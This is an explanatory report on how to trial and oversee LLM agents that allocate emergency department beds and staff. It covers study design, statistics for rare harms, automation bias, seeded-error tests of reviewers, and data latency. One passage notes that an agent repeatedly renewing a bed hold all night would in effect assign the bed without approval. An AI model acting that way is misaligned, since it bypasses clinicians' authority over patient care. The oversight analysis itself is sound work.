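In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital starts with normal practice and changes to the new system at a randomly chosen time. None changes back, so nurses don't have to alternate between two ways of working. With four hospitals and three-month steps, the schedule might be:

| Hospital | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 | Months 13–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
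| A | Normal | Agents | Agents | Agents | Agents |
| B | Normal | Normal | Agents | Agents | Agents |
| C | Normal | Normal | Normal | Agents | Agents |
| D | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal | Agents |

Hospitals use the agents mostly in the later months, so anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of the agents. If months 10 to 15 fall in a bad winter, a simple comparison of "agents" with "normal" would make the agents look responsible for the winter's queues. The analysis therefore has to compare hospitals within the same months. It should also leave out each hospital's first weeks with the system, when staff are still learning to use it and patients admitted before it started still fill the wards.

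Canadian researchers chose this design to test SurgeCon, a programme for managing surges, in four EDs over 31 months. *Factors Influencing SurgeCon Implementation in Four Canadian Emergency Departments* describes software that calculates a surge score and triggers preset responses. A score of 40, for example, alerts staff and directs less urgent patients to the waiting room. Four hospitals is a small number for such a trial. They can start in only 24 different orders, so even a perfect result could occur by chance about 4% of the time. Hospitals in one city may also affect each other, since an ED that diverts fewer ambulances shortens queues at neighbouring EDs.

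A stepped-wedge trial appeals to managers who have already decided to buy a system, because every hospital eventually gets it. For the same reason, the trial needs a written rule for stopping the rollout if the first hospitals do worse.

### Outcomes to measure

Trials should count everyone who competes for the same beds and staff, including patients the agents never mention.

| Outcome | Suitable measure | What can distort it |
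|---|---|---|
| Time to physician, by acuity level | Median and slowest tenth at each level | The agents change the levels themselves |
| Boarding | Total hours from bed request to arrival in a ward bed | Doctors request beds later |
| Patients who leave unseen | Share of all arrivals | A quiet month |
| Deterioration while waiting | Unplanned moves to resuscitation or intensive care | Closer monitoring finds more cases |
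| Deaths | Deaths within 30 days of arrival, in or out of hospital | Too few events |
| Staff workload | Patients per nurse, bed moves and time spent on the system | An average hides one overloaded ward |
| Effects on other wards | Cancelled operations, delayed intensive care discharges, patients on the wrong specialty's ward | The trial records only ED data |

Hospitals may not have usable data for some of these numbers. Schippers and colleagues had to leave boarding time out of their crowding model because staff had not reliably recorded when they decided to admit or discharge patients. A hospital with that problem would have to start recording those times reliably before it could find out whether agents reduced boarding.

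The last two rows matter because a faster bed search can move work elsewhere. *Barriers, Facilitators, and Strategies for Sustaining the Hospital-Wide "One Bed" Model* reports that nurses at the Chinese hospital that pools its beds said patients could move quickly, but medical cover, nursing skills and supplies did not keep up. Better access to beds could therefore come with heavier nursing workloads and uncertainty about which team was responsible for a patient.

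Deaths are the most important outcome, but using them as the main outcome would make the trial too long. Suppose 5% of admitted patients die within 30 days and the agents could reduce this to 4.5%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 28,000 patients in each arm, before any correction for similarities between patients treated on the same shift. At 33 medical admissions a day, this would take nearly five years. A trial could detect a change in total boarding hours much sooner, while monitoring deaths and deterioration in case it needed to stop early.

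The hospital should name its main outcome before the trial starts. If it tests ten unrelated outcomes and the system affects none of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

### The statistics of rare harm

Suppose the agents make 3,000 independent decisions without a severe error, such as sending a patient who needs a heart monitor to a bed without one. The true error rate might still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives, to a close approximation,

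p = 3 / n

so 3,000 clean decisions show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. At 200 decisions a day, that still allows one severe error every five days. A single error among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

Cheng and colleagues applied this rule to patients whom the extra team sent home from triage. They found no harm among 196 such patients, so the true rate of harm could be as high as 1.5%. They looked for harm only in patients who came back to the same hospital within 48 hours.

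Live testing takes a long time to show that severe errors are rare. By the rule of three, a hospital needs three years without a severe error, or 219,000 decisions at 200 a day, to be 95% confident that such errors happen less than once a year on average. The rule also assumes that errors are independent and that their rate stays constant, and a bed allocation system could easily break both assumptions.

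The decisions have to be independent. If the same four patients wait all night and the system reconsiders them every five minutes, it makes hundreds of recommendations but only a few separate decisions. A bed board that stops updating can also spoil every decision in a shift. A cautious analyst would therefore count days instead of decisions. At 200 decisions a day, 3,000 decisions without a severe error take 15 days, and 15 days without one show only that severe errors occur on no more than 18% of days.

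The limit also depends on reviewers noticing the errors. If they detect only half, the limit after 3,000 decisions with no detected errors doubles to 1 in 500. Errors are especially easy to miss in advisory mode, where a nurse may ignore a dangerous recommendation and book another bed without reporting it. The hospital should count that as a system error even though no patient was harmed, particularly if it is considering autonomous mode, where no nurse would be there to catch it.

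Near misses are more common than severe harm, so they give information sooner. The hospital can count plans that the rule checker rejected, dirty rooms that staff discovered before a porter left, and isolation needs that a nurse had to add. A rise in these counts can give a warning before any patient is hurt, though it doesn't measure the rate of severe harm.

### Live and prospective evidence so far

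A PubMed search in December 2026 found no controlled live trial in which LLM agents allocated beds or staff. Hospitals and companies may have run unpublished pilots. In related work, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited how several models assign nurses when the patient's gender changes (*Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation*). *Fight for the People's Health* describes an LLM system for groups of Chinese hospitals, whose management agent analyses operating data and advises on scheduling.

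The closest controlled trial of an LLM in live care, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested support for treatment decisions rather than resource allocation. It randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to use electronic records with or without LLM assistance, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the LLM group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the LLM, but the uncertainty range was 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers found no sign of harm and concluded that any benefit was probably modest. Even a clear benefit would be weak evidence about bed allocation, because following good treatment advice for one patient doesn't usually leave less for the next, as assigning a bed can.

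Most AI tools tested in emergency departments are older kinds of software than LLM agents. Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, reviewed 23 studies published up to February 2025, none of which used a generative LLM. Of the 20 that evaluated a tool's impact, 8 were live or prospective and 7 used only past data. The researchers also sorted 20 of the studies by purpose, and only 4 of those were about operations.

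#### Predicting admissions and crowding

The largest prospective comparison with staff is the New York study by Nover and colleagues. In September and October 2024, 574 triage nurses at six EDs recorded whether they expected each patient to be admitted. The researchers compared 46,912 of these predictions with those of a machine-learning model, which combined decision trees with BERT, a small language model that classifies text but doesn't write it.

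| | Nurses | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| Admitted patients identified | 64.8% | 70.8% |
| Predicted admissions that were right | 52.2% | 60.6% |

Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve accuracy. The published figures imply that about 20% of the patients were admitted, so a rule that predicted "not admitted" for everyone would have been right about 80% of the time. The bottom row is more relevant to bed management, because it implies that if the hospital had held a ward bed for every patient the model flagged, about four in ten of those beds would have been for someone who went home. The study did not test the model in real time, and nobody used the model's predictions to manage beds.

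The crowding model that Schippers and colleagues published in June 2026, known as CRAMMED, has not had a live test either. It is a neural network that predicts whether a Dutch ED will be diverting ambulances, or close to it, within the next hour. The researchers trained and tested it on 27,864 visits from 2023. CRAMMED had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for a standard crowding score. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen crowded moment a higher score than a randomly chosen uncrowded one. However, at a setting that caught 85% of crowded periods, only 17% of CRAMMED's alarms were right, so a charge nurse who called in extra staff at every alarm would usually do so unnecessarily.

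#### Tools that changed patient care

CONNECT-AI, a South Korean system, came closer to allocation. It recommended hospitals to ambulance crews based on bed occupancy and available procedures. *A Novel Artificial Intelligence–Enhanced Digital Network for Prehospital Emergency Support* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the system in two regions in 2021. Each region spent 16 weeks with the system and 16 weeks without it, with a one-week gap between the two periods. One region started with the system and the other started without it. The assignment was not random.

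The main outcome, the share of trips that were long, was slightly worse with the system (29.7%) than without it (27.5%). Among patients with fever or breathing problems, who were hard to place during the pandemic, the share was lower with the system (30.1%) than without it (36.5%). In the ED, 1.1% of patients in the system group died, compared with 1.5% of the controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

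Kim and colleagues also report that only 0.64% of patients died when crews followed the system's choice of hospital. This is weak evidence of a benefit because crews decided when to use the system. Only 2,226 of the 14,853 patients were in the system group, even though both regions had as many weeks with the system as without it. The control group therefore apparently includes many patients whose crews could have used the system but didn't. Comparing all patients in "on" weeks with all patients in "off" weeks would have avoided this problem. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, cite the trial for its lower mortality and the gain among patients with fever, but omit the worse overall result.

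A Mayo Clinic hospital in Arizona tested a simpler tool. Researchers used machine learning on nearly 50,000 past visits to predict who would need an ED bed, then turned the results into a decision tree that staff could follow without new software. INFORMS's *Simple Triage Protocol Cuts ER Wait Times Without Adding Beds or Staff* describes a 13-week field trial with 11,015 patients. The average stay fell by 11 minutes, or 4.2%, according to HealthDay's *Protocol IDs Patients Who Can Be Treated While Seated in the ED* (2026). That figure compares stays before and after the change, so other changes in the department could have contributed.

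Before-and-after comparisons are common in this field. *Interventions to reduce emergency department overcrowding and their effects on patient outcomes*, an April 2026 review of measures with and without AI, found one cluster-randomised trial among 15 studies.

| Study | Technology | Did it affect patient care? | Generative LLM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nover and colleagues | Decision trees and BERT | No | No |
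| Schippers and colleagues | Neural network | No | No |
| Williams and colleagues | Decision trees | No | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Machine learning | Yes | No |
| Mayo Clinic Arizona | Decision tree from machine learning | Yes | No |
| Kenyan clinics | LLM assistant | Yes | Yes |

### Distribution shift and monitoring after launch

A system that passes a trial can still get worse if patients, practice or data later change, a problem known as distribution shift. Saleem and colleagues describe a tool that uses triage notes to predict admissions. Its accuracy fell from 83% to 74% in live use.

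The drift study by Williams and colleagues, published in July 2026, shows how a hospital could miss such a decline. They trained a model on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017, then replayed 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The average AUC rose slightly, from 0.860 on the earlier data to 0.875 on the later visits, but the average error in the predicted number of beds needed each day rose from almost zero to 7.4.

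Both results can be true because AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients. The hospital had about 208 visits a day, so overestimating every patient's chance of admission by 3.6 percentage points would make the forecast about seven beds too high without changing the ranking. Retraining the model every three or six months cut the average error to between 4.0 and 4.5 beds, with no clear difference between the two schedules. Even with retraining, the error grew over the years, and the worst quarter coincided with Western Australia's first large wave of COVID-19.

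An LLM system could also drift if the supplier replaces the model, or if someone edits a prompt to fix one problem and causes another. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* advises hospitals to consider repeating validation after any change to models, prompts, data sources or permissions. The count of error-free decisions should restart as well, since 3,000 such decisions by the old model don't establish an upper limit on the new one's error rate.

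Monitoring needs limits that trigger a response. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a May 2026 review of reviews, found that researchers widely recommend monitoring but rarely specify how much decline should lead to action. A hospital could derive a limit from its own trial. For example, if staff normally reject 20% of 200 daily recommendations and each decision is independent, the rate would typically vary by about 2.8 percentage points from day to day by chance. A rate above 28.5% would then be very unusual and should prompt a review. Real decisions are linked, which makes large swings more common, so the hospital should check the limit against the daily variation in its own data. A sudden fall in rejections should also prompt a review, because staff may have stopped checking the recommendations.

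The system's success can also bias the data used to retrain it. If the agents give a monitored bed to a patient who seems likely to deteriorate, and early treatment prevents the deterioration, the record shows a patient who stayed well. A model retrained on many such records could predict that similar patients don't need monitoring. One safeguard is for staff to allocate beds without the agents during a few randomly chosen periods after launch, each long enough for the patients already on the wards to leave. These periods would show whether the agents still help, and they would keep staff in practice.

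## Clinical oversight of recommendations and actions

Suppose the system in the 2 a.m. example runs in approval mode, and the bed manager taps "approve" for the side room while on the telephone to another ward. The log records a human decision, but if the room was dirty and her screen showed it as clean, she had little chance of stopping the mistake. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, warn that having a professional at the end of a workflow doesn't prove that the review was informed, timely or independent, or that it could have stopped the action. Of the 28 reports they reviewed, 13 covered systems that met their definition of agentic, and only two of those tested the system with nurses in live care.

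### What a reviewer needs

Effective oversight needs a named person with the authority to refuse. Suppose an agent recommends using a bay bed, which depends on moving a nurse from the surgical ward. The bed manager can refuse the bed, but only the site matron can move the nurse. If one button approves both, the bed manager is approving a staff move she has no authority to decide. The software should split the plan and send each part to the person responsible for it.

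The person reviewing a recommendation needs enough information to judge it. For the side room, they need to know when someone last marked it clean, which words in the triage note suggest influenza, and which patients will keep waiting if the woman with fever gets the room. The reviewer also needs time to check anything doubtful, which may involve ringing the ward.

The bed manager needs a way to stop or reverse an action after approving it. A booking is easy to cancel until the porter sets off, so the software could wait for a second confirmation before sending the porter. The hospital also has to decide what happens when nobody answers a request. If the bed manager is busy with an emergency, the request should pass to a named deputy after a few minutes. Silence should not count as approval, because the software would then act autonomously on the busiest nights.

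### Four decisions and three modes

An LLM agent's autonomy should depend on how urgent a decision is, how easily staff can reverse it and how much harm a mistake could do. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026) uses similar criteria to sort LLM tasks into three tiers. It places triage in the most restricted tier, for use only in supervised research or pilots. The tiers are the agreed judgement of six specialists and have not been tested prospectively.

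Applied to an ED, the same reasoning might give these limits for a system that has already done well in advisory mode:

| Decision | Time available | Can staff reverse it? | Serious harm if wrong | Most freedom to allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next bed for a patient | Minutes | Easily, until the patient moves | A heart patient has no monitor | Approval |
| Moving a nurse | Up to an hour | Partly, after a second handover | Nobody notices a patient getting worse on the ward she left | Advisory |
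| Opening overflow space | An hour or more | Slowly, once it has patients in it | Patients lie in an area with too few staff | Advisory |
| Diverting ambulances | Minutes | Not for ambulances already sent elsewhere | A critically ill patient travels further | Advisory |

Approval mode suits bed assignments because there are many of them and the booking itself is routine. Moving a nurse requires a conversation, since the roster may not show that the nurse is the only person on the ward who can manage a particular drain. Opening overflow space requires the same conversation about several nurses at once.

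Diversion is the hardest case because it is both urgent and dangerous. The attending physician or nurse in charge is already on duty and can decide within minutes, so urgency is a weaker reason than usual to let software act alone. When they call the ambulance service, they may also learn that the next hospital is full, which the ED's own records wouldn't show.

Autonomous mode could suit smaller steps, such as asking for a room to be cleaned or holding a free bed for 15 minutes while the bed manager decides. Even these steps need limits, because software that renews a 15-minute hold all night has in effect assigned the bed without anyone's approval.

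### Forty recommendations an hour

If a system makes 40 recommendations an hour and each takes 90 seconds to check, the reviewer needs

40 × 90 = 3,600 seconds

which is the whole hour. Covering every hour of the week would take about four and a half full-time posts, before holidays and sickness. It would also leave no slack. If recommendations arrive at random, the average one waits 45 seconds for the reviewer's attention at 20 an hour and almost 7 minutes at 36 an hour. At 40 an hour, the queue keeps growing.

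Hospitals can reduce reviewers' work by grouping related recommendations, reviewing only those above a risk threshold, or checking a random sample. The table below compares these methods using invented but plausible figures. In this example, two of every 40 recommendations are wrong, which amounts to 48 errors a day. A reviewer catches 80% of the errors she sees when she checks recommendations one at a time, and 60% when she checks them in groups of four, at three minutes a group. The threshold selects the riskiest 10 of every 40 recommendations, which include 70% of the errors.

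| Method | Review time per hour | Errors caught per day | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 40 separately | 60 minutes | 38 | Errors made by a tired reviewer |
| Check 10 groups of four | 30 minutes | 29 | One bad booking among three good ones |
| Check the riskiest 10 | 15 minutes | 27 | Errors that look routine |
| Check 4 at random | 6 minutes | 4 | Nearly everything |
| Check the riskiest 10 and 3 of the rest at random | 19.5 minutes | 28 | Most errors that look routine |

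Checking a random sample stops very few errors, but it is the only one of the three shortcuts that gives an estimate of how many get through. Adding three random checks to the threshold takes four and a half minutes an hour and shows whether the threshold still flags the right cases.

A model's confidence is a poor basis for the review threshold when the bed board is wrong, because the model can be confident in assigning a dirty room that is marked clean. Better triggers for review include old data, a patient who needs a monitor or isolation, and a recommendation that conflicts with the two-line priority rule. Grouping bed recommendations also helps, since a reviewer who sees four patients and two rooms together can judge who would go without a room.

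### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

These catch rates depend on reviewers forming their own view. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, makes that less likely. It can lead people to follow bad advice or overlook a problem the software didn't mention.

The clearest evidence about LLMs comes from a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. One group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. That group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 14.0 percentage points lower after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) than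 those of the group given sound recommendations, and its first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

If the three sound cases were unaffected, the loss on the three flawed ones was about 28 points. Some of that loss may not be automation bias. No group worked without an LLM, so the difference combines the harm from bad advice with the missing benefit of good advice.

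Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded 46 physicians' answers to questions about skin conditions before and after they saw an LLM's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In the 48 decisions where the physician was right at first and the LLM was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 31 times (64.6%).

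Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts dropped a correct estimate for a wrong AI one in about 7% of 560 assessments. The rate was similar under time pressure, but the errors appeared larger. The 7% understates the risk because the 560 assessments include some where the AI was right.

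The study closest to nursing work used a predictive algorithm, not an LLM. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes how 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated their concern for patients they were monitoring remotely. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, while the most misleading predictions worsened it by more than 100% on the researchers' measure.

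Supervision can also work well. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial of an LLM called AMIE. General cardiologists reported clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, but they usually spotted these, and the cardiologists and AMIE together made fewer errors overall.

All these experiments concern diagnosis or monitoring, and none tested bed managers, for whom automation bias could be stronger or weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more as its output gets harder to check. A physician in an experiment has the whole case on the page, whereas a bed manager may have to ring a ward to find out whether a room is clean. But an experienced bed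 manager often knows things that the software doesn't, such as which ward has just had a death, and that gives her a reason to object.

### Explanations and warning signals

Explanations often fail to help people catch errors in AI advice. In the Ohio State study, some participants saw notes on the patient data that didn't support the algorithm's wrong prediction, and the prediction still dominated their judgement. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the LLM's step-by-step reasoning did not help either, although that estimate is very imprecise.

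Sources can make bad advice more persuasive. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the LLM's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. This comparison was not randomized, and physicians already inclined to accept the LLM's answer may have judged its sources more favorably.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. A bed recommendation should therefore come with a few facts a nurse can check by ringing the ward, such as "Marked clean at 1.50 by the ward", rather than a fluent account of why the side room best serves patient flow. Saleem and colleagues add that less experienced clinicians in 12 EDs found model outputs harder to interpret, so the screen also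 has to be clear to new charge nurses.

Asking people to decide before they see the advice also reduces over-reliance on it. A bed manager could decide first for one patient in ten without losing much time, and the hospital would then have a record of her independent judgement.

Another approach is to warn people which advice to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it wrong. One group also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three LLMs of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both signals together, so it doesn't show which one helped. The traffic light would have a serious weakness if used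 for beds, because three models that read the same out-of-date bed board could all give a dirty room a green light.

### Alert fatigue and overrides

Warnings lose their value if there are too many. A charge nurse who had responded to a few false alarms from a crowding model like CRAMMED would have good reason to ignore the next one.

*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* surveyed 239 nurses at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2025. Alert fatigue was more strongly associated with the intention to override AI alerts than any other factor measured. The nurses fell into three groups: 26.8% tended to trust AI too much, 41.0% had balanced trust and 32.2% resisted it. The resistant nurses felt least safe speaking up in their teams. The survey measured intentions at one point in time, so it can't show whether fatigue causes overrides or how often nurses override alerts in practice.

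If those proportions held in an ED, more prominent warnings might help the nurses who trust the software too much but make the resistant ones more resistant. A better first step is to remove warnings that nobody needs to act on. *NAVIGATE-AI Nursing Framework* recommends tracking overrides and signs of alert fatigue, and letting nurses override the software without fear for their jobs.

The number of overrides is hard to interpret without the reasons for them. A nurse who rejects ten recommended beds in a night because the rooms are dirty is catching unsuitable recommendations, as oversight is meant to do. But if she rejects them because the prompt interrupts her during a resuscitation, the hospital should change when the prompt appears. Having her tap one of five or six listed reasons would distinguish these cases without adding much work.

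### Why agreement says little about oversight

Evaluations often report how frequently people and software agree. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice*, for example, gives agreement rates of 76% to 92% between AI triage and expert nurses. Such figures describe consistency, but they don't reveal whether a nurse would catch a dangerous mistake. Imagine 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and three reviewers:

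| Reviewer | Agreement with the software | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 of 50 |
| Rejects 50 at random | 95% | 2 or 3 of 50 |
| Rejects only the wrong ones | 95% | 50 of 50 |

The second and third reviewers have the same agreement rate, though one is nearly useless and the other perfect.

A better test of clinical oversight is to plant wrong recommendations among the real ones and measure the share that reviewers catch. The planted errors should resemble those the system could make: a bed without a monitor for a patient with chest pain, a side room that still needs cleaning, or a nurse from a ward that is already short-staffed. Some should leave out a patient who needs a bed. The hospital should also count how many sound recommendations reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

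Tests of reviewers must not put patients at risk. In approval mode, code can block a booking planted as a test and reveal the test as soon as the reviewer decides. In advisory mode, staff make the booking themselves, so code cannot block it and these tests should use a simulated bed board. Simulated tests are safer but may overestimate how well reviewers perform, because the reviewers know they are being watched and are not interrupted by phone calls.

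With only 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is rough: if reviewers catch 40, the true rate could be anywhere from about 66% to 90%. Reviewers who expect a planted error every hour also look harder than those who expect one a month, so the hospital should keep planted errors rare and spread them across day and night shifts. It should use the results to fix the screen or the workload, not to discipline nurses, which would teach staff to reject anything unusual.

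Hospitals can use the catch rate to estimate how many seriously wrong recommendations will get past reviewers. If 10 in every 1,000 recommendations are seriously wrong and reviewers catch 80% of them, two in 1,000 get through. At 200 recommendations a day, that averages one every two and a half days. The Ohio State researchers recommend testing people and algorithms together, with good, mediocre and poor output from the algorithm. For bed allocation, this could mean repeating the test with a bed board that is an hour out of date.

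### Keeping charge nurses in practice

A reviewer can catch an error only if she knows what a good decision looks like and what is happening in the department. The nurses in charge at Addenbrooke's got much of that knowledge by walking round. If software suggests each move, a nurse may walk round less, and after some months she may know only what the screen shows and have no independent information to check the suggestions against.

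There is no direct evidence on whether relying on LLMs weakens charge nurses' ability to reason independently. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports fears that trainees who treat LLMs as answer engines will lose this ability, but these fears come mostly from opinion pieces and surveys. Research on office work cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that people given fluent AI help felt they understood a subject when they had learned least. Allocation skills may be less vulnerable, since a charge nurse still meets patients and colleagues throughout a shift.

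A hospital could measure the effect cheaply. Once a week, before looking at the screen, the nurse in charge would name the three sickest patients, the next two beds likely to open and the ward under most strain. Someone would compare her answers with the records and track the results for a year. In a draft position statement, the Emergency Nurses Association (2025) already treats triage competence as something to keep checking through knowledge tests, observation and record audits, and hospitals could also keep checking competence in running a shift.

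The occasional periods without the agents that help with monitoring would also prepare staff for system failures. New charge nurses should probably learn the job before they use the agents. ACEP's *Statement of Principles* (2026), which emergency medicine organisations approved in July, similarly recommends that trainee physicians first demonstrate clinical reasoning and then use AI under supervision.

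### Must a person approve every decision?

Professional bodies mostly want people to keep the final say. The ACEP statement reserves authority over patient care decisions for emergency physicians. The American Nurses Association (2026) published the findings of an April expert meeting. According to Pennic (2026) in *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*, these findings make nurses the final authority in all care decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, the American Academy of Nursing likewise wants AI to support nursing judgement, not replace it. In Britain, RCEM issued its position on AI in emergency medicine in 2022, and its 2025 statement deals with trainees' reflective practice.

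These positions leave gaps in how beds would be allocated. Physicians and nurses can't both have the final say when they disagree about which patient gets the last monitor. Keeping authority over decisions is also different from approving each one. A charge nurse, for example, has authority over a junior nurse's work without signing off on every task.

One reason for clinicians to approve every patient-level decision is that they may have information the software lacks. For example, a nurse may have seen that a woman with dementia becomes frantic when she is alone, which would make a side room a bad choice. A clinician can also answer to the patient's family for the decision. A faulty system may repeat the same mistake in every cycle, and a reviewer who notices it can prevent further repeats. No controlled live trial has tested LLM agents assigning beds, so hospitals have little evidence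 that removing this approval step would be safe.

The argument against requiring clinical approval is that it can become a formality. A nurse who has to clear 40 recommendations an hour on top of her other work will approve most of them unread. Patients wait longer, and the log lists her as the approver when something goes wrong. Pennic reports that the American Nurses Association's experts found the division of liability between nurse, hospital and developer dangerously unclear, with nurses' licences at risk. ACEP calls for shared accountability, and under the NAVIGATE-AI framework nurses should not bear sole responsibility for a system's limitations. El Arab and colleagues found no study that tested how responsibility or redress works after an AI error. Adding a person also does not guarantee better decisions. In a 2026 randomised trial cited in *AI Consilium*, physicians working with AI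 did better than physicians with conventional resources, but had no automatic advantage over the AI alone.

The objection that human review causes delay is weak for ward beds, because ninety seconds, or even seven minutes, adds little to the hours that admitted patients already board. Delay matters more for treatment spaces in the ED, where a level 1 patient can't wait for someone to approve a recommendation, though staff would normally move that patient at once without consulting any software. The objection that review shifts blame onto the reviewer is stronger, because a hospital can make her responsible for a decision by adding an approval button, without giving her the time or information to assess it properly.

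Seeded testing can show whether approval is worth the time it takes. Checking 1,000 bookings at 90 seconds each takes 25 hours. If 10 are seriously wrong and reviewers catch eight, each error prevented takes about three hours of a nurse's time, which most hospitals would accept. If reviewers catch only one, preventing it takes all 25 hours. In that case, the hospital should return the software to advisory mode, cut the number of recommendations, and use some of the 25 hours to have a nurse check the bed board against the beds on the wards. It shouldn't conclude that the software is ready to act alone, because nine in ten of its serious errors were already getting through.

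## Data feeds, downtime, security and cost

Someone has to compare the bed board with the wards because software can allocate only what the hospital's records show. A system that recalculates every five minutes would need at least these feeds:

| Feed | What it must include | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Admission, transfer and discharge messages | Every arrival, bed request, move and departure | Within a minute |
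| Bed status | Occupied, dirty, clean or closed, and when that last changed | Within a minute |
| Rosters | Who is on shift, who has called in sick, and each nurse's skills | Before each shift, then at every change |
| Triage notes | Full text, vital signs and acuity level | When the nurse saves them |
| Results that affect placement | Influenza swabs, for example | When the laboratory releases them |

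Hospitals store these data in different ways. Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a common standard for exchanging health records, reduces the work of translating between them. Lee and colleagues built their simulated hospitals on it. But FHIR doesn't help when nobody has recorded the information. For example, a roster may list four nurses without showing that only one of them can look after a patient on a heart monitor.

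### Late entries and fast decisions

Software has no record of an event until a sensor detects it or someone enters it. For *The Limits of Humans in Data Gathering*, Bradley, Barbosa and colleagues (2026) had observers time six routine events during operations at a children's hospital in Wisconsin. Nurses entered about half of the events late, by 13.4 minutes on average. The recorded time was wrong by more than a minute in 1.3% of entries made at once and 38% of those made more than 20 minutes late. Delays and error rates may be higher or lower in emergency departments.

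Recalculating more often barely reduces the time it takes for a late-entered event to be included in the system's calculations. With an entry delay of 13.4 minutes and a cycle every five minutes, this takes 15.9 minutes on average. With a cycle every 30 seconds, the rate at which one GE HealthCare display updates its surgical forecasts, it takes 13.7 minutes. The hospital would pay for ten times as many cycles to save about two minutes.

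Little's law gives the effect on the bed board. If six patients an hour leave their treatment spaces, and staff enter half of those departures 13.4 minutes late, the board wrongly shows an average of

6 × 0.5 × (13.4 / 60) = 0.67

spaces as occupied. This wastes space but is fairly safe. A late arrival is more dangerous, because an occupied bed looks free and the system may send a second patient to it. In the Wisconsin study, nurses entered 41% of patients' arrivals in the operating room late, by an average of 24 minutes.

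Emergency department records can also list patients who have already left. *Length of stay as quality indicator in emergency departments*, which uses a German registry, notes that administrative staff may close a patient's file some time after the patient has left. *Characterization of emergency department abandonment using a real-time location system* reports that people who walk out before seeing a doctor stay on the record until someone notices.

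A new record system can make recorded times less accurate for a while. *Operational data integrity during electronic health record implementation in the ED* (2013) compared recorded times with direct observation of 260 patients at one American ED. After the change, 26.7% of the times for a clinician's first evaluation and 14.6% of exit times were wrong by more than ten minutes. For eight days, the software recorded every discharge at 23:59. The hospital also changed the meaning of "disposition decision" for admitted patients, from the ED physician's order to the admitting physician's. If an allocation system gave points for hours waited since that decision, patients whose admitting physician was slow to give the order would receive fewer points.

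The system should therefore store both when an event happened and when someone recorded it. It also has to decide how long to wait for a missing entry. Suppose a porter collects the woman with fever at 2.10 a.m. and the ward never records her arrival. An alert after ten minutes will often be a false alarm caused by late typing, but waiting an hour leaves a lost patient unnoticed for that long. *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* describes the same trade-off for medication records. Bradley and colleagues suggest sensors that detect patients and beds as they move. These would shorten the delay, though a location tag can't show whether a room is clean.

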